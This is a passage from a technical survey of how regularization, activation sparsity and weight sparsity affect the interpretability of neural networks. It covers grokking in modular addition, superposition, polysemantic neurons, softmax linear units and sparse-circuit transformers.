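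Weight decay has a more striking effect when a network can solve a task in two different ways, as in grokking, the delayed switch from memorizing to generalizing. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail what one such network computes.

Their network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, as a clock adds hours and wraps around at 12. It is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it with strong weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on the test pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

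The finished network treats addition as rotation around a circle. It picks a frequency k, sets w = 2πk/113, and then:

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a list of values, represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
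3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

One frequency does not separate the candidates clearly. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and the one that is off by 8 would score 1.4.

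Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. The five frequencies, with a sine and a cosine for each, correspond to ten directions in the MLP's activations. When the researchers kept only those ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed only those ten, the network did worse than guessing at random. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

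Few trained networks have such a complete explanation, but this one wasn't easy to understand neuron by neuron. Most neurons specialize in one frequency, but dozens share each one, including 44 for k = 14. The structure became obvious only after the researchers applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes later work that found two algorithms in transformers trained on modular addition, a "Clock" method like the one above and a less familiar "Pizza" method.

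### What changes before test accuracy jumps

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They removed the five frequencies from the network's outputs and measured the loss on the training examples. This should raise the loss only a little if the network relies on memorization, but a lot if it relies on the circular algorithm. They found three phases of training.

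| Phase | Passes through the data | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, and the network does not use the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The network comes to depend on the five frequencies and its weights shrink, but test loss stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The weights shrink sharply and test loss suddenly drops |

The network had thus learned the general algorithm well before it did well on new pairs, but the memorized answers kept interfering with its outputs until they were removed. Nanda and colleagues attribute the last two phases to weight decay because the weights shrank throughout both. Barez and colleagues regard grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this way of tracking a circuit during training.

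### Why the general rule costs less

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason why weight decay removes the memorized solution. A network can usually lower its loss by making its correct answers more confident, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. If two circuits both give correct answers on the training data, the one that needs smaller weights for the same confidence will end up stronger. Grokking occurs when the general circuit needs smaller weights than the memorizing circuit but takes longer to learn.

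Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorization needs smaller weights than the general rule. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which they could only memorize, and others on enough data that they relied almost entirely on the general rule. For a given level of confidence, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, and the networks using the general rule did not.

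The explanation also led them to predict behaviour that they believed nobody had reported before:

- **Ungrokking.** A network that already generalizes should go back to memorizing if it continues training on a small enough part of its data. It did, and test accuracy fell from high to near zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes. As predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect where this happened.
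- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, so the network might settle at middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did so, including one that ended at 83%.

Ungrokking shows that weight decay favours whichever solution produces the right training answers with the smallest weights, whether or not that solution is general or readable. It may be an elegant algorithm when there are many training examples, but it is a lookup table when there are few.

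### Other regularizers and grokking without any

Nanda and colleagues also replaced weight decay with other regularizers. Without any regularizer, the network never generalized. Dropout at rates of 0.2 and 0.5 produced grokking in all three runs at each rate, but an L1 penalty didn't produce it at any of three strengths. They speculate that the circular algorithm needs computation spread over many neurons, which weight decay and dropout allow but an L1 penalty discourages. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they applied the L1 penalty through the optimizer's main update and weight decay separately from it.

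The dropout networks were also harder to describe. At a dropout rate of 0.2, they used eight or nine frequencies, and the circular formula explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in their outputs, compared with 95% for the main network trained with weight decay. At a rate of 0.5, the formula explained 86% to 89%. Few studies measure, as this one does, how well the same explanation fits networks trained with different regularizers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may come from the dropout networks needing longer to train. The redundancy that dropout encourages may also contribute.

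Networks can grok without weight decay, however. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that did so on modular arithmetic, even though their total weight size rose throughout training. Varma and colleagues had already called grokking without weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent has a similar built-in bias toward efficient circuits, which weight decay strengthens. That would explain why networks still grok without weight decay, but more slowly. It would not by itself explain why the weights grow, so weight size is probably an incomplete measure of what makes a solution easy for training to reach.

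Grokking also depends on limited data. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add five-digit numbers and gave it new examples at every step, training and test performance improved together. When they restricted it to 700 examples, it grokked. Developers often train language models on most of their text only once, so weight decay may have less memorized material to remove.

### Fewer directions in attention

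A version of the rescaling argument applies to attention. Each attention head computes which tokens to attend to using the product of its query and key weight matrices, with no activation function between them. This product can be split into independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The rank is the number of directions with nonzero strength, so a low-rank head compares tokens in only a few ways.

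Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that an L2 penalty on the two matrices has the same minima as a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product. This is the matrix version of |ab|, and it pushes weak directions to exactly zero. They illustrate this with a simplified linear network. If the data call for five directions with the strengths in the first column below, their formulas give these results for λ = 0.4:

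| Strength the data call for | Penalty on two multiplied matrices | Penalty on one matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 |

The same penalty removes two directions in one design and none in the other.

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained transformers with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to make up 95% of the total. Stronger weight decay substantially lowered the rank of the query-key product and of the product that determines what a head copies. They found similar results in a vision transformer.

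Weight decay on attention had little effect on perplexity, a measure of prediction error. With weight decay of 0.1 on the MLPs, raising the attention setting from 0 to 0.1 to 0.25 changed perplexity from 11.72 to 11.67 to 11.70. Weight decay on the MLPs had a larger effect. With the attention setting at 0.1, raising the MLP setting from 0 to 0.25 improved perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52.

They also found that the attention matrices in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model were balanced as the theory predicts. This suggests that weight decay acted on the singular values during training, but not that it removed many directions.

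### Fewer features in superposition

Weight decay can also control how many features a model stores. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) adapted Elhage and colleagues' toy model to compress 1,000 features into 10 to 100 dimensions. Some features appeared much more often than others. In one version, the second most common feature appeared half as often as the first, the third appeared a third as often, and so on.

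They varied weight decay from −1 to 1, where negative values push each feature's direction toward a length of 1 instead of shrinking it. They counted a feature as represented if its direction was longer than one half. With weak or negative weight decay, the model represented nearly all 1,000 features in overlapping directions. With strong weight decay, it represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions. The change was gradual and occurred across a range of feature frequencies.

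The features that disappeared were mainly the rare ones. A likely reason is that representing a feature reduces the loss in proportion to how often it appears, while a direction of a given length adds the same weight decay penalty for every feature. Rare features are numerous, so losing them all raises the loss substantially. With 39 dimensions and the frequencies above, the 39 most common features account for only 57% of all feature activity, and a model without superposition would miss the other 43%. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that models with more superposition had lower loss at the same size.

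The features that survive weight decay are easier to separate because they overlap less, but the model also represents less information about its input. These features don't necessarily line up with individual neurons, because rotating them doesn't change the L2 penalty.

Liu and colleagues expect weight decay to reduce superposition in language models too, but they did not test this. They examined four families of language models with up to about 70 billion parameters and, treating each token as a feature, found strong superposition in the matrix that turns the residual stream into predictions. Weight decay is standard in language-model training, so the usual amount is evidently not enough to prevent strong superposition there.

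### Stronger weight decay in language models

Han, Bordt and colleagues ran the closest available test in larger models for *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026). They trained Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, varying weight decay around the usual setting of 0.1.

In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the query-key product had nearly full rank at a weight decay of 0.1 and roughly half that rank at 1.0. The product that determines what a head copies stayed close to full rank even at 1.0. Kobayashi and colleagues found a stronger effect, with a noticeable reduction in rank at 0.1. Han and colleagues note the disagreement but don't establish its cause.

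They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognize whether a film review was positive and which of four topics a news article covered. Probes generally did better at every layer of models trained with stronger weight decay, so the information was easier to extract. But a probe can draw on every dimension of the residual stream at once, so its accuracy doesn't show whether a few identifiable neurons hold the information. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

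The effect of weight decay on performance depended on how long training lasted. With 20 tokens of training text per parameter, settings between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the lowest loss. With 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 was the best of the three settings tested, with a loss of 2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. However, the models trained at 0.3 and 1.0 performed better than the one trained at 0.1 after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. A laboratory might therefore use more weight decay for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

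None of these language-model experiments measures legibility directly. Rank limits how many directions a person would have to examine in an attention head, but it does not determine whether each direction has a recognizable meaning. No published study appears to have trained language models that differ only in weight decay and then compared how many of their neurons people could explain, or how small and faithful their circuits were.

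## Do penalties on neuron activity give each neuron one meaning?

Weight decay affects neurons only indirectly. Developers can also restrict activations directly, so that only a few neurons fire on any one input. They hope that a neuron that rarely fires will have a single recognizable reason for firing. This often works in toy models, although one neuron can still represent two unrelated features by chance. Among language models, the largest measured gain in interpretability comes from a very small one. Much larger models now have equally sparse activity, but their developers wanted speed and didn't check what the neurons mean.

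### Three ways to keep most neurons silent

An L1 penalty on activations pushes weak activations to exactly zero. Unlike a penalty on weights, it lets a neuron be inactive on one input and active on another.

The rescaling from the previous section can shrink this penalty without changing which inputs a neuron fires on. Changing a ReLU neuron's input and output weights from 2 and 2 to 0.2 and 20 makes its activation, and therefore the L1 penalty, ten times smaller. Weight decay largely prevents this, because the L2 penalty on the two weights rises from 4 to 200.

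A top-k rule keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't shrink the activations it keeps, but it allows the same number for simple and complicated inputs. Neurons that never reach the top k also get no training signal, so they can stay permanently inactive, or "dead". A third option is a competitive activation function, in which strongly activated neurons suppress weaker ones.

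All three methods limit how many neurons fire at once, but they don't limit how many meanings each neuron has. A neuron that fires on 1% of inputs could be responding to ten unrelated features, each present in 0.1% of inputs.

A strict limit can also favour monosemantic neurons that are inconvenient to interpret. In the earlier example with four shapes in four colours, the eight-neuron code activates two neurons for a green square, while the sixteen-neuron code activates only one. If every active neuron has the same activation, the L1 penalty is half as large for the sixteen-neuron code. Each neuron in that code has one meaning, but a reader has to learn sixteen meanings instead of eight.

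### Equal loss, different neurons

Scherlis and colleagues attribute polysemantic neurons to a shortage of neurons. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that how training proceeds also affects whether neurons are polysemantic, even when there are plenty of them.

Researchers trained a network to undo a compression. Each input had 512 features, each active one time in 64, so an average of eight were active at once. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers, and the network, which had 1,024 ReLU neurons, had to recover the original values. To score a neuron, the researchers turned on each feature alone and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses. They counted the neuron as monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

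They then trained versions that differed only in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The final losses were practically the same, but at low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. The polysemantic neurons in the other networks were therefore not necessary for good performance.

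The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A neuron with a bias of −0.3 stays inactive until its weighted input exceeds 0.3. Because 512 features share 64 numbers, each active feature slightly disturbs the signals for others, and a negative bias filters out these small disturbances.

Jermyn and colleagues used this observation to steer training. They started the biases at around −1, so low that no neuron fired and the neurons received no gradient from the loss. They then applied a little weight decay to the biases alone, which gradually moved them toward zero until neurons began to fire, and turned the decay off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with similar or slightly lower loss.

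Jermyn and colleagues compared this method with L1 penalties of various strengths on the activations. The network with negative starting biases was about as monosemantic as the best L1 network and had lower loss. Too strong an L1 penalty hurt performance, and too weak a penalty left more neurons polysemantic. An L1 penalty changes which solutions have the lowest total loss, while the starting bias only changes which solution training reaches. They suggest that developers could combine the two methods.

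Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 65 highly polysemantic neurons, close to the number of input dimensions. Together these neurons made a small, roughly linear adjustment to every output, so the researchers could explain them as a group. They could not explain the networks that relied mainly on polysemantic neurons.

The method had limits that fit the shortage explanation:

- With 256 to 512 neurons for the 512 features, the more monosemantic networks had slightly higher loss. With more than 512 neurons, they had lower loss.
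- When an average input contained about 128 active features, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.
- On a second task, which involved computing absolute values, negative starting biases were not enough. The network also needed a high learning rate or slower decay of the biases.

In these experiments, giving each neuron one meaning did not hurt performance when there were enough neurons and few features were active at once. Nobody knows how many features a language model uses, so it is hard to say whether its layers have enough neurons.

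### When two features land on the same neuron

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that random starting weights can cause features to share a neuron, even when there are more neurons than features. An earlier post on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how this happens.

The toy model has n features and m neurons, with an L1 penalty on the neurons' activations. It sees one feature at a time and must reproduce it. Each feature starts with small random weights on all the neurons. Let S be the sum of the squares of those weights. Reproducing the feature requires S to be close to 1, while the penalty shrinks every weight at a constant rate. Ignoring a constant factor and the influence of other features, a weight of size w changes at the rate

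(1 − S)w − λ

The first term is larger for larger weights, but the second is the same for all of them. With S = 0.9 and λ = 0.01, a weight of 0.15 grows at a rate of 0.005, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at the same rate. The threshold between growing and shrinking is λ/(1 − S), which is 0.1 here. As the small weights disappear, S moves closer to 1 and the threshold rises, which eliminates larger and larger weights until only one remains. The feature usually ends up on the neuron that started with the largest weight for it.

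Two features collide if their largest starting weights are on the same neuron. Wherever the first feature's largest weight is, the second has a 1 in m chance of matching it. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so

expected collisions = n(n − 1)/(2m)

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs and an expected 4.95 collisions.

The outcome of a collision depends on the signs of the two weights. If the signs match, each feature interferes with the other, and at least one of them loses its place on the neuron. If the signs differ, the neuron's value is positive for one feature and negative for the other. The ReLU on the output turns the unwanted negative signal into zero, so the model reproduces both features correctly. Nothing in the loss then separates them, and the neuron stays polysemantic. Signs differ in about half of all collisions, which gives the following results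 for 100 features:

| Neurons | Expected collisions | Expected polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5 | 24.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.95 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons matched this prediction fairly well. The formula gives about 64 polysemantic neurons when there are 256 neurons in total, and 4 when there are 4,096.

Widening the layer therefore helps, but removing every shared neuron this way requires a very wide layer. The number of neurons needed grows with the square of the number of features, so reducing the expected number of shared neurons to one takes about 2,500 neurons for 100 features and about 250 billion for a million. With ten neurons per feature, though, only about 5% of features share a neuron, however many features there are.

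Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the neurons can cause this kind of sharing. Noise can make activity sparse without an explicit penalty. In image autoencoders trained on noisy inputs, for example, the neurons' biases become more negative as the noise increases.

The toy model makes two assumptions that may not hold in real networks. First, its training data never contains two features at once. A commenter on the post predicted that the effect would shrink, perhaps to nothing, if features did appear together. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely coincide in practice, but agreed that someone should test the prediction. Second, the model's neurons can take negative values, which ReLU neurons cannot. Features in a ReLU layer would need another way to share a neuron harmlessly, such as appearing in different contexts that the network can tell apart.

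Jermyn and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that such collisions are common. With 512 features and 1,024 neurons, the formula predicts about 64 shared neurons. Yet in their run with the highest learning rate, every feature had at least one neuron that was monosemantic or nearly so. Their features often appeared together, and their neurons used ReLUs. But that run had no L1 penalty, so it isn't a direct test.

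If accidental sharing turns out to be common, it may be fixable without a larger network. In the post, the researchers suggest duplicating a shared neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and continuing training. Ideally, each copy would then take over one of the features. They did not test this.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to get the same benefit in language models by changing the activation function. They published this work shortly before their toy models of superposition. In a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, each neuron's output depends on the inputs to the whole layer:

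outputᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …)

The fraction is the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. A neuron with a large input gets most of the total and suppresses the others. The table applies the formula to a layer of four neurons. In it, "length" means the L2 norm.

| Inputs | Outputs | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.79 |
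| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 1 |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | 5.83 | 2.69 |

The first two inputs have the same length, but a feature on one neuron keeps almost all of its length, while a feature spread over four neurons loses three quarters of it. This pushes training toward putting features on single neurons.

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Following the SoLU with a layer normalization, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size, removed this drop. Models with up to about 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and training slowed by less than 1%.

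To test legibility, some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each one, they looked at text on which it fired strongly and had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

| Models | Ordinary activation function | SoLU with extra normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% explainable | About 60% explainable |
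| 64 layers | 33% explainable | 42% explainable |

The gain in the smaller models was large and consistent. It also had practical value, because the researchers had previously made almost no progress in interpreting neurons in early layers. In the early layers of the SoLU models, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

The result for the largest model is much weaker. With 60 neurons per model, a difference of nine percentage points is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognize. Part of the gain in smaller models came from the normalization, since a 16-layer model with the extra normalization but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two.

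### Features that SoLU may have hidden

The normalization that restored performance may also have let features stay spread across neurons. If SoLU shrinks a distributed feature, the normalization can enlarge it again before the next step of the computation. The normalization also removes most of the competition between neurons. SoLU divides every output in the layer by the same denominator, which changes only their overall size, and the normalization cancels that change. Later layers would receive the same numbers, apart from small numerical differences, if each neuron computed xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) before normalization.

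The raters saw activations from before normalization, but the rest of the network used the normalized ones. To compare the two, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. After normalization, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron, but the researchers had the same impression of many others.

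They therefore called SoLU a double-edged sword. It made some features easy to study but may have made others harder to find than in an ordinary model, and someone who looked only at the clean activations might not realize that anything was missing. Performance recovered when distributed features could pass through again, which they considered moderate evidence that language models rely on superposition.

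Elhage and colleagues also later came to think that their legibility test is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models. A neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly, and SoLU encourages large, clean activations. The 60% figure is best read as the share of neurons whose strongest activations are easy to explain.

### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

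A top-k rule sets weak activations to exactly zero, so a later step can't enlarge them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, applied one to a five-layer language model trained on short children's stories. They trained 35 versions with different widths and limits on active neurons, and studied one with 8,192 neurons in each MLP, at most eight of which could be active on any token.

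The test covered 100 randomly chosen neurons. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per MLP | Active at once | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
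| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Width alone made the neurons slightly easier to describe, but most of the improvement came from the limit. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

The test still favours strong activations. GPT-4o-mini based its descriptions on the strongest ones, and the researchers were more likely to choose strongly activating examples for the sorting task. The exact zeros make hidden weak activity less of a concern here than in the SoLU models, but a better test would give weak activations equal weight.

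The sparse neurons also made it possible to explain individual predictions using few neurons. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to reach 95% of that probability with all other MLP neurons set to zero. Some responded to individual words, some to a character's hunger, and some promoted the word "eat". When the researchers removed just those eleven, 20% of the original probability remained, so the prediction did not depend entirely on them. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons also reached 95% of the original probability, and the median was 12. These counts cover only MLP neurons, not the attention heads that move information between words.

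The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model to reach the same loss. The trade-off between sparsity and width was milder among the sparse models. A formula fitted to all 35 models implies that tightening the limit from 64 active neurons to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, which a layer 2.3 times as wide would make up for. Dead neurons limit how much widening the layer can help. In the studied model, 3.5% of neurons were dead, compared with 22.9% in a version twice as wide, even though the researchers regularly reset inactive neurons during training.

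Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of the sparse ones. Each dense neuron mixed the roles of roughly 150 sparse neurons. This is direct evidence that fitting a sparse computation into fewer neurons makes them polysemantic, although it comes from a deliberately sparse model.

### Sparse models built for speed

A neuron with an activation of zero contributes nothing to the next step, so a computer can skip some of the work. This gives developers a commercial reason to train for sparse activations. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026), from Sakana AI and NVIDIA, used ReLUs and an L1 penalty to make MLP activations sparse in models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters.

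Their 1.5-billion-parameter model has 5,632 neurons in each MLP. Without the penalty, an average of 911 neurons, or about 16%, were active on a token. With the setting the researchers recommend, the average was below 30, or about 0.5%. The average fell as models got larger, from 39 active neurons in the smallest model to 24 in the largest.

| Parameters | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Change in inference speed | Change in training speed |
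|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | +21.9% |

Average accuracy over seven reasoning tasks barely changed, but the effect on loss may matter more. At penalties up to one and a half times the recommended strength, loss rose by as much as 2%, which Cetin and colleagues call negligible. In the SoLU experiments, a change of 0.01 in loss was equivalent to a change of roughly 5% in model size. If the same conversion applied here, a 2% increase on a loss of 2.5 would be like losing about a fifth of the model's parameters. The recommended penalty should increase loss by less. Switching to ReLUs may also reduce performance slightly, since most recent language models use smoother activation functions that perform slightly better.

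Some models become sparse without a penalty. *BitSparse* (2026), a paper on saving memory, measured models that square the output of each ReLU. In a 162-million-parameter model, the share of inactive neurons rose from about 50% to 82% early in training. In the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, the share averaged 93%.

These models are far larger than the one trained on children's stories, but they have not had the same legibility tests. Cetin and colleagues examined which tokens activate the most neurons. Fragments of web addresses and of contractions, such as "doesn", activated few, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. This shows roughly which tokens the model uses more computation on, but not what any neuron represents. Running the description test on matched models with and without the penalty would show whether the sparsity that makes these models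 faster also makes their neurons easier to understand.

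## What happens when almost every weight is forced to zero?

Limiting how many neurons fire at once still leaves each neuron connected to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead. They trained transformers whose weights are almost all zero and found that circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. They could follow one of these circuits completely from input to output. They released the work in November 2025 and presented it at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026.

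### Why few connections discourage spreading

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the goal as a network with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections. Because connections are limited, each extra place where the network stores a feature uses up some of them.

Suppose two neurons write a feature to the residual stream and three later neurons read it. If the feature sits on a single dimension of the stream, which Gao and colleagues call a channel, the five neurons need one nonzero weight each. If it is spread equally over four channels, they need four each, for a total of 20. Spreading the feature this way leaves an L2 penalty on those weights unchanged and doubles an L1 penalty, but it quadruples the number of nonzero weights. Because the total number of nonzero weights in the network is fixed, the 15 extra have to come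 from other computations.

Limiting the number of nonzero weights does not directly rule out polysemantic neurons, because two unrelated features need about as many connections when they share a neuron as when they have separate ones. But sharing is mainly useful when neurons are scarce, and a sparse network can have many more neurons with the same number of nonzero weights.

The limit on nonzero weights also encourages features to line up with individual residual channels, which makes those channels meaningful. An ordinary transformer can work equally well with its residual stream rotated, but in a sparse one, the rotation would fill the weight matrices with nonzero entries and exceed the limit.

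### Training the sparse models

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers, 2,048 residual channels and a context of 256 tokens. They learn from Python code generated by larger OpenAI models, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of more varied code. Each training step works as follows:

1. AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer with weight decay, updates every weight, including those that are currently zero.
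2. The procedure zeroes all but the largest entries, keeping the same fraction in every weight matrix.
3. The fraction to keep falls slightly before the next step. It declines in a straight line from 100% over the first half of training, then stays at its target, which is as low as 1 in 1,000.

The same limit applies to biases and token embeddings. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again only if a single update makes it larger than one of the entries that would otherwise be kept.

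Gradually reducing the number of nonzero weights substantially helped training, but only when the learning rate rose at the same time. Gao and colleagues scaled an ordinary learning rate schedule in proportion to one over the square root of the number of nonzero weights. They also kept at least four nonzero weights on every neuron and attention channel so that fewer would go dead. This minimum slightly complicates the results, because it worsened the loss and may have preserved some neurons that do nothing useful.

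The models also limit activations, allowing only the largest quarter of the values to be nonzero at each point where a layer reads, processes or writes information. This is much milder than the limit of eight active neurons out of 8,192 in the model trained on children's stories. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between performance and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

One component stays dense, a table that adjusts the prediction using only the latest token. This means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow each other. The table is large but easy to interpret.

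### Finding the smallest circuit

In each of the 20 Python tasks, a model chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to choose the right closing quotation mark, and another is to choose what follows a variable's name, which requires tracking whether the variable holds a set or a string.

Gao and colleagues divide the model into very small parts. A node is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

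They find a circuit in four steps:

1. Give every node an adjustable number, called a mask, between −1 and 1. If the mask is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, its activation stays frozen at its average over the training data.
2. Adjust the masks to minimize the task loss plus a charge for each node kept. Like the L0 count, an on-off switch provides no useful gradient, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.
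3. Search for the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15.
4. Count the edges between the remaining nodes, and take the geometric mean of the counts across tasks.

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 86% would have a loss of 0.15. A model that guessed between the two options would have a loss of 0.69. The masks are the same for every prompt and every token, so a circuit has to work for the whole task.

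Tuning the search involved 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. Before scoring a circuit, the researchers rescaled and shifted its final outputs, because pruning often left the probabilities badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this correction is justified in general.

### Smaller circuits and the cost in performance

The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code, and the ratio was similar at every task loss tested. Gao and colleagues also tried the reverse, freezing only a circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

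The edge count may exaggerate the difference, however. Pruning removes nodes, not individual edges, and in a dense model almost all the connections between the remaining nodes are nonzero. Ten channels feeding ten neurons make 100 edges in a dense model, even if most of the weights barely matter. In a sparse model where each neuron is connected to two channels, they make 20 edges. Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be better.

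They then varied the size and sparsity of the models, using between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights and up to 1.9 billion weights in total.

| Change | Loss on ordinary code | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
| Wider layers, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Usually larger |

Making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but worsens its performance, while making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights can improve both. Suppose a matrix connects 1,000 channels to 4,000 neurons with 40,000 nonzero weights, which gives each neuron ten inputs on average. Doubling both dimensions while keeping 40,000 nonzero weights reduces that to five. The wider network also has more places to put each connection, so it can represent everything the narrower one could and more.

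This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants a model to be both capable and interpretable. But the extra zeros make training less efficient on current hardware, and Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as equally capable dense ones.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

Small circuits are only useful if people can understand them. Gao and colleagues spent about a day studying each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. The simplest uses 12 nodes and 9 edges to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

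Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. A token attends most strongly to earlier tokens whose keys match its query, and receives a weighted average of their values. The circuit uses one such head:

1. The token embeddings represent single and double opening quotation marks on different residual channels.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer convert these into two new signals. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark and so detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
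3. In a later layer, the attention head uses the detector as its key and the type signal as its value. The final token therefore attends to the opening quotation mark and copies its type.
4. The head writes the type to another residual channel. A positive value makes the model predict a double quotation mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

The query appears to be constant, which means the head looks for an opening quotation mark whatever the current token is. To check this, the researchers replaced the query with a fixed value throughout the training data. This raised the loss less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero did, so the simplification is good but not exact.

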